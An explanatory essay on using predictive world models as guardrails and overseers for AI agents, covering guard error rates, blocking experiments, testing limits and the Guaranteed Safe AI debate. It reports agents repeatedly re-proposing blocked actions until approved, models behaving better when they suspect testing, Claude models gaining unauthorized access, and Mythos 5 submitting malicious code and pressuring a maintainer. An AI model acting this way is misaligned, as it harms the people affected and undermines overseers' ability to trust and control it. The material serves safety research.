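The useless guard is more accurate because nearly all the actions are harmless. The useful guard raises 63 alarms, but only 14 are real. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful instead of 20, only about 1 alarm in 72 would be real, and a person reviewing the alarms might stop paying attention.

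An action that passes the useful guard has a 6 in 937 chance of being harmful, or about one in 156, down from one in 50 before the check. But in the earlier example of a command that could destroy a thousand hours of work, blocking was worthwhile at any risk above one in 60,000. The risk after passing this guard is still far higher than that, so a pass would not justify running such a command.

Published results often omit recall, the share of unsafe steps that a system catches. In a test on recorded WASP runs, Chen and colleagues report that SafePred classified 90.6 percent of steps correctly and raised false alarms on 4.5 percent of safe ones. At those rates, it would have caught fewer than half of the unsafe steps if they made up a tenth of the total, and about four fifths if they made up three tenths.

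Zhao and colleagues did measure recall. They gave seven language models the beginning of a recorded run and the agent's next action, and asked whether that action or a particular later one would break a safety rule. The models looked up to six actions ahead in digital office tasks and up to three in simulated household tasks. They were often accurate overall but missed many risky actions, and several models' recall fell sharply beyond the first action. But Qwen-AgentWorld, the model trained to simulate software, kept a fairly stable recall when it judged later actions directly instead of simulating every step in between.

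The models weren't given the actions the agent would take after its next one, so they had to predict those actions as well as their consequences. This may be why they missed some of the risks. A guardrail can reduce this problem by prompting the agent for its plan, as SafePred does, provided the agent follows that plan.

### Advice compared with blocking

In the main part of their study, Zhao and colleagues compared agents working without predictions, with predictions they could request as advice, and with a guardrail that blocked any action it predicted to be harmful. By default, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

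The table shows the results for the digital tasks. Safety adherence is a score out of 100 that falls when the agent oversteps its limits on tools, files or information sharing. Task completion, also out of 100, gives partial credit for unfinished work.

| Agent | Adherence: none | Advice | Blocking | Completion: none | Advice | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
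| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Blocking improved adherence for all four agents, though three of them completed less of their work. Advice made two agents slightly safer and two slightly less safe. In the household tasks, blocking raised the share of runs in which the agent was confirmed to have completed the task safely from 20 to 33 percent for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but lowered it for the other three.

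Blocking also used more tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), because every proposal needed a prediction and every refusal led to another proposal. Token use rose about sixfold in the digital tasks and threefold in the household ones.

Predictions seem to have failed as advice partly because agents often didn't request them. Agents requested a prediction in 25 to 47 percent of the digital runs and in at most 16 percent of the household runs. In the digital tasks, they changed their next action after about 90 percent of predictions, but corrected at most 20 percent of unsafe actions.

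Using another model as the predictor didn't help either. When Qwen3.5-27B predicted the consequences of its own actions, blocking raised its adherence by 8 points. The gain was 3 points with Gemini-3.7-Flash as the predictor and 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Where the gains come from

To find out whether the content of the predictions mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered them before they reached the guardrail's final check and the agent. Four of the five alterations spoiled or removed the explanation but kept the verdict on whether the action was risky. The fifth inverted the verdict as well, so that the guardrail blocked actions it considered safe and approved those it considered dangerous. In a separate condition, the researchers replaced the prediction with the real result of trying the action on an isolated copy of the environment. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B:

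| What the guardrail used | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Correct verdict with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result of the action | 84.7 | 78.3 |

"Correct" here means only that the verdict was the predictor's own. The inverted guardrail got the best safety score, but the agent completed almost nothing. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, inversion gave a perfect adherence score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

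Inverting the guard in the example of 1,000 actions shows how this can happen. The inverted guard would stop 937 actions and approve 63, including 14 harmful ones. The normal guard missed only six harmful actions, so inversion would do more harm if the agent kept proposing the same actions. But an agent that can't get most of its actions approved will rarely reach the later stages of a task, where many of the risks arise. A guardrail can therefore earn a high safety score by keeping the agent from working, so the score means little without the agent's completion rate.

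When unrelated text replaced the explanation but the verdict stayed the same, the guardrail still blocked actions the predictor flagged as dangerous, which was enough to keep Qwen3.5-27B's adherence high. The explanation seems to have helped the model find an acceptable alternative, since it completed less work without one. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, adherence fell too when the explanation was missing or corrupted. These results don't show that the verdicts were uninformative. Zhao and colleagues did not test that directly by blocking the same number of actions at random.

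This also explains why their findings don't contradict those from *JANUS*. Xiong and colleagues removed the forecast their guard used to reach its verdict, and the guard performed worse, while Zhao and colleagues mostly kept the verdict and changed the explanation that came with it.

Compared with normal predictions, real results raised adherence from 72 to 82 for Gemini-3.7-Flash, which also completed slightly more work, but slightly lowered it for Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. Inaccurate predictions were apparently a large part of the problem for Gemini-3.7-Flash. However, the trials covered only one action at a time, and a harmless action can set up a harmful one later.

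A guardrail can also block a dangerous action and then approve it when the agent proposes it again. In one run of a household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, and the guardrail approved the action with the strip still live.

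Repeated attempts make a harmful action more likely to get past a guardrail, even if the guardrail never becomes more lenient. If the guardrail has a 70 percent chance of stopping the action on each attempt, and its errors are independent, the action has a 66 percent chance of getting through at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.7³). Real errors are probably not independent, but an overseer should still measure recall over a series of revised proposals, since a persistent agent will keep revising.

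A prediction of no risk can also wrongly reassure an agent. In an office task, an agent asked the predictor about a compliance report before filing it. The predictor found no violations, and the agent took this as confirmation and filed the report. The evaluation recorded a breach of a rule about access to another case.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

Even a perfect simulator may not help if agents fail to use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment to try out actions in. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, solving box-pushing puzzles and controlling a robot arm. The study measured task success, not safety.

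Access to the copy lowered the average success rate of six models by 4 to 8 percentage points, left one unchanged, and raised two by 1 or 2 points. Some models rarely used it. GPT-5 tried out an action in 21 percent of tasks, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7 percent. Llama-4-Maverick tried one in nearly every task, but its success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. Requiring the models to simulate each action first made the results even worse.

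Qian and colleagues found that agents often kept replanning without making progress or misread what the simulation showed. The agents also tended to seek confirmation of a single guess instead of comparing several options. They succeeded less often on tasks where they ran more simulations, although this may be partly because agents simulate more when a task is hard.

All nine models are old by the standards of late 2026. Simulations did help GPT-5, one of the strongest, on the frozen lake, raising its success rate from 77 to 89 percent, so newer models may use them better. But the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested were newer, and they also rarely asked for predictions or used them to correct unsafe actions. This supports using guardrails that can block an action regardless of how the agent responds to the warning.

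### Testing agents in simulated environments

Developers can also use simulation to test how an agent behaves in dangerous situations before they release it. In ToolEmu, an early system that Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model generated the responses of tools such as email or banking software. Testers could therefore try an agent on risky tasks without building the tools or endangering anyone's account. Another language model then assessed whether the agent had behaved safely.

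Xiong and colleagues used a more elaborate version to produce training data for their guard. Separate language models wrote the user's request, specified the tools, acted as the agent and invented the tools' responses. For some runs, the simulator hid an attacker's instructions in those responses. A reviewer model rejected runs that were incomplete or didn't contain the intended risk. GPT-5.5 then labeled the remaining runs at key decision points, which gave 75,180 examples.

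This method can produce rare and dangerous situations in large numbers, but mainly those that its designers thought of. If the simulator doesn't model how a Windows junction can redirect a deletion into another folder, an agent that ignores junctions will look safe. As with robots tested inside video models, a simulation can reveal real hazards but can't show that there are no others.

Testers can avoid invented responses by running real software on an isolated machine, but the isolation has to work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

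### When the agent suspects a test

Even a perfectly realistic environment can mislead testers if the agent behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic looked for test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during automated behavior tests. It found signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's report on the model and objects that Anthropic didn't report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

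A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), tested Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34 to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The blogger calls the work tentative, and telling a model about a test may affect it differently than its own suspicion that it is being tested.

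The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because an agent that wrongly believes its situation is simulated may do real harm. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The researchers warn that such invalid justifications could make agents harder to monitor. According to pre-release tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming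 harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested, since that behavior may not continue after release.

Their replays also show that an agent's own predictions don't always restrain it. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

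## How can an overseer test where a learned model stops being reliable?

A model can correctly predict the effects of thousands of ordinary commands and still be wrong about the one that deletes live files. An overseer needs to find such weaknesses before relying on the model, and preferably before an agent finds them. Some checks need only the training records, while others need a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where the overseer can run commands safely.

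### From the query to the sandbox

The overseer first has to write the query precisely enough to score the answer. For example, "Is this command safe?" is too vague. A better query is "If the agent runs this command on this server now, will any file without a backup disappear within 24 hours?", which specifies the action, the state, the harm and the time frame. This precision also matters because the results of the later checks apply only to queries of the kind they tested.

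The overseer can measure coverage by counting the training records that resemble the query in both state and action. Counting states and actions separately could hide a missing combination, such as deleting a folder that contains a junction. A low count is a good reason to distrust the prediction, but a high count is a weaker reason to trust it, because the records may leave out a detail that matters or an update may have changed what the command does.

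The next check is to hold out whole groups of data, such as every use of one command, every record from one machine, or everything after an update, much as the cyclone researchers held out all strong tropical storms. Holding out random rows is a weaker test because a random row usually comes from the same run as some of the training rows, so the model may be able to predict it by copying its neighbors. If someone assigned the held-out actions at random, the test can also reveal confounding. Passing shows only that the model predicted well under the particular change that the developers held out. If they have five software versions and hold out each in turn, they get only five tests of how well the model predicts after an update, even if each version supplies thousands of rows.

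A sandbox allows a more direct test:

1. Save a snapshot of the machine.
2. Run one command and record the result.
3. Restore the snapshot, run a different command and record that result.
4. Have the model predict both results from the snapshot.
5. Compare the real difference between the results with the predicted difference.

Comparing the differences between results exposes a model that always predicts no change. Such a model can score well on each result separately because most files stay the same. The overseer should also run the same command twice from the same snapshot to see how much the results vary on their own.

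This sandbox test shows the results of two different actions in the same situation, which ordinary records don't. But a sandbox can't reproduce a remote server, a colleague's reaction or next month's audit. The overseer hardly needs the model if there is time to run every proposed command in the sandbox, so the test is most useful for deciding whether to trust the model when there isn't time.

The overseer can also start rollouts from many snapshots and plot, for each step, the share of rollouts whose error exceeds a set tolerance. Averaging the error could hide a few rollouts that go badly wrong. The curve shows how far ahead the model is usable for the kinds of actions tested, but only up to the length of those rollouts.

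The overseer should also score rare harms separately, measuring recall and false alarms. For driving, *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests checking whether the system identified the possibilities that should have changed its decision.

### What 300 successful tests prove

Suppose a model makes no errors on 300 independent held-out interventions. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is

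(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The overseer can therefore rule out failure rates above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. For n tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/n. A single failure in 300 raises it to about 1.6 percent.

These limits are high compared with the risks that matter. In the earlier example of the thousand hours of files, the threshold was one failure in 60,000. To show that the failure rate is below that, the overseer would need about 180,000 tests without a failure. For rare harms, the limit depends on the number of harmful commands in the test, not on the test's total size. A guard that catches all 30 harmful commands in a large test could still miss nearly 10 percent of such commands.

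Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They conclude that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. By the same calculation, confidence in that figure is only 63 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take three million miles without an intervention. They also warn that the figure may no longer hold if other people start driving more aggressively around self-driving cars.

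The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the 300 interventions came from ten machines, and the model was either right about everything on a machine or wrong about everything, the overseer has done only ten independent tests. The limit is then 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

It also assumes that future interventions come from the same source as the tests. Suppose one command in 200 from that source involves a junction, and the model gets every such command wrong. The model still has a 22 percent chance of passing all 300 tests. If an agent's work then often involves folders with junctions, the model will fail repeatedly, even if the agent isn't looking for commands that the model wrongly approves.

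One remedy is to draw the tests from the agent's proposals while the guardrail is running. The limit then applies to that agent with that guardrail, until the developer changes either one or the agent learns to behave differently.

### Warning signals

Once the model is in use, the overseer doesn't know the right answer and has to look for signs that a prediction may be wrong.

Disagreement among several models is one such sign, but it misses errors that the models share, as it did for planners. If two guards each miss 1 percent of harmful commands and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.01 percent of those commands. But if both learned from records without junctions, they may miss exactly the same commands, and the second guard would catch nothing that the first missed.

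Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, doesn't solve this either. Ma and colleagues note that better calibration can't recover a hazard the model doesn't represent. If the model's description of a street leaves out the spot where a pedestrian could be hidden, calibration won't make the model account for that pedestrian.

Distance from the training data is another common signal, but Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, shows that it guarantees little without further assumptions. Suppose we know only that the true rule fits the training data and that its output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. At a distance d from the nearest training example, two such rules can differ by as much as 2Ld, so no learner can guarantee an error smaller than Ld. A learner can therefore guarantee an error of at most ε only within a distance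 ε/L of the data, however large its network is. For computer commands, L can be enormous. For example, replacing one folder with a junction hardly changes a directory listing, but it can completely change what a deletion destroys.

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin for new predictions. Suppose the overseer has the model's errors on 99 test cases and uses the 90th smallest as the margin. The error on a new case from the same source is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 errors, so the margin will be wide enough at least 90 percent of the time. This guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model's margin may be too wide to be useful.

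The 90 percent is an average over all cases, so the margin could be too narrow for every destructive command if such commands are rare. The guarantee also fails when new cases come from a different source. If the overseer knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become, reweighting the test cases can restore the guarantee. But reweighting doesn't help with a kind of command that the test cases don't include.

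### Calculating a horizon from the model itself

Wang's main proposal, from June 2026, is a way to calculate how far ahead a model can predict without comparing it with new data. It uses the model's Jacobian, a table showing how much each number in the predicted next state changes when each number in the current state changes slightly. If the Jacobian shows that small errors grow by at most a factor of Λ per step, an initial error ε stays within a tolerance r for at least

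log(r/ε) / log Λ

steps, rounded down. (The full formula subtracts a correction because it may measure distance differently in different states.) With an initial error of 0.001, a tolerance of 0.1 and a growth factor of 1.5, the horizon is 11 steps. Making the initial error ten times smaller extends it only to 17.

This horizon is close to the real one only if Λ is close to the real growth factor. Wang shows that Λ can be this close in systems where the directions in which errors grow stay clearly separate from those in which they shrink. For networks trained on a textbook system of this kind, the calculated growth rate was 1.17 to 1.26 times the true one, which made the horizons slightly too cautious. If a built-in check finds that the directions are not clearly separate, the method gives no guaranteed horizon. This happened with four other chaotic systems, so it is likely with most realistic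 models.

In such cases Wang falls back on an estimate of the average growth rate. On a simplified 40-variable model of the atmosphere, the resulting horizons were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.26. Two other methods did about as well, but measuring disagreement among four models required training all four, and conformal prediction required real outcomes for comparison. The estimate was good only because the network had the system's symmetry built in. An ordinary network predicted single steps about as well, but the growth rate computed from its Jacobian was about 3.4 times too high, so accurate single-step predictions don't guarantee an accurate horizon.

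A more basic limit is that the calculation covers only how errors grow inside the learned model. A model that always predicts no change has a growth factor of 1, and so an unlimited horizon, even though it is wrong whenever anything changes. Wang estimated the horizon from the average growth rate for 84 published models of simulated control tasks, such as making a figure walk, and compared it with real errors. In 42 of the models, small errors didn't grow, so the method gave no horizon, but the predictions of 29 still went wrong. Of the other 42, only 11 had a real horizon within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate.

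The estimate was also far too high for V-JEPA 2-AC, a model from Meta that predicts what a robot's camera will see. The estimated horizon was about nine steps, but on real robot recordings the error exceeded the tolerance at the first step. This was partly because Wang had reused the tolerance from the control tasks. Wang concludes that anyone using such an estimate should also check it against real outcomes.

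### Finding the errors that caused a bad decision

A single model error may ruin a plan even when hundreds of others are harmless. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, propose a way to find the errors that made an agent do worse in reality than in the model. They take a recorded run and, at a chosen set of steps, replace what really happened with what the model predicts. Then they rerun the episode, keeping the original events at the other steps where possible, and measure how the agent's score changes. Each step's contribution to the score difference is its Shapley value, a weighted average of how much the score changes when that step is added to each possible set of other replaced steps.

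A run of T steps has 2ᵀ such sets, too many to try. Li and colleagues therefore begin with the two halves of the run, discard any half that makes no difference, split what remains, and repeat. For a run of 1,750 steps, 11 rounds are enough to reach single steps.

They tested this on the video game Pong. An agent that won with a full score of 21 in the ordinary game scored only 15 when the screen sometimes went black. Only two of the blackouts caused the lower score, and the one at step 536 did not affect the score until about step 600. The method found the responsible blackouts in runs of up to 3,000 steps with at most 156 reruns. A version without the splitting failed on runs of 1,000 steps even with 5,000 reruns. Ranking the errors by size would not have singled out the two responsible blackouts, because every blackout hid the whole screen.

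The experiments used the ordinary game in place of a learned model and the altered game in place of reality. The method assumes that only a few errors matter, that their effects don't cancel out, and that no hidden factor confounds the results. It also needs a way to restore the environment at any step, which a sandbox can provide for a coding agent. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could use the method after a failed run to decide which commands need more training data, but they have not yet tried this.

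### Proofs of safety

All these tests cover a sample of situations, and a capable agent may find others. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems in critical roles need a mathematical guarantee, which they would build from three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those effects are
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
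- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system can remain a black box because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them, but this reasoning does not apply to the world model. On the paper's scale from 0 to 5, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, as are most of the neural networks in the earlier sections. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited.

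Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world, and AI that writes better proofs doesn't help with that. If the model treats junctions as ordinary folders, the verifier can correctly prove that a command is safe even though the command will destroy live files.

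Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the proof can take the model's uncertainty into account. Suppose it covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε, the chance of an error at each step, is 0.1 percent, the chance of no errors is about 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. The 0.1 percent figure also needs justification. Testing it would take about 3,000 steps without an error, sampled the same way as the steps in actual use. An agent that selects its own actions breaks that condition.

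They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This may be true, but the accurate model could be inside the AI system, where the overseer can't use it. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is an advantage, because other people can then examine and dispute them.

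Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. For the coding agent, a cautious model could assume that any junction may lead to live files. It would then block every deletion through a junction, even without information about where the junction leads. But it would also block harmless deletions, and a model cautious enough to cover everything might block every action.

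In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that such models could be both correct and useful for nontrivial safety properties. Another commenter asks how anyone would build one for human psychology. Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, replies that designers can often avoid the hard question. In his example, they can stop an AI system from making dangerous DNA without modeling which sequences harm people. A board of experts can approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof only has to show that the machine makes only those.

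This approach suits limits on what an agent can touch. Proving that a command can't change anything outside the project folder, even through a junction, requires an accurate model of the file system, whose rules programmers wrote and can inspect. The proof doesn't require a model of the company, but it also doesn't show that the files inside the folder are safe to delete, because that depends on whether somebody will need them, for example for next month's audit.

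Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system during use, switching to a trusted backup if observations contradict the world model, and requiring new approval after a limited time. Monitoring can stop a series of bad actions, but it comes too late if the first one is irreversible.

### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictive guardrail called Scientist AI. It would generate theories that explain its data, give each a probability, and use them to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. It would have no goals of its own, and so no reason to mislead the overseer about an agent's plans.

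*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper by Bengio and others, explains how training might achieve this. The training data would distinguish facts from claims, so that the predictor would treat "the agent reported that the folder was empty" differently from a direct check of the folder. Training would also never reward a prediction for what happens after somebody acts on it. Under these and other assumptions, the paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes harm by systematically understating risks. The paper doesn't yet provide an algorithm for sorting facts from claims.

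The proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It defines safety relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, not relative to the truth. An honest predictor trained on data without junctions could therefore approve the deletion.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives an upper limit on the true probability of harm. To calculate it, we multiply each theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then divide the largest product by δP, where P is the true theory's initial probability and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Unlike the limit from 300 tests, this one holds for every action, including those an agent selects.

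The limit is extremely cautious. Suppose δ is 5 percent and the true theory started with a probability of 10 percent, so δP is 0.005. If a single theory has a probability of 1 percent and predicts a 50 percent chance of harm, the limit rises to 100 percent. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, any theory that predicts certain harm must have a probability of at most one in 20,000. If the true theory is not among the candidates, P is zero and the limit is uninformative.

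*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also includes independent verification and operational controls. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, Scientist AI could estimate the risk, while separate controls tested the patch and limited which machines it could reach.
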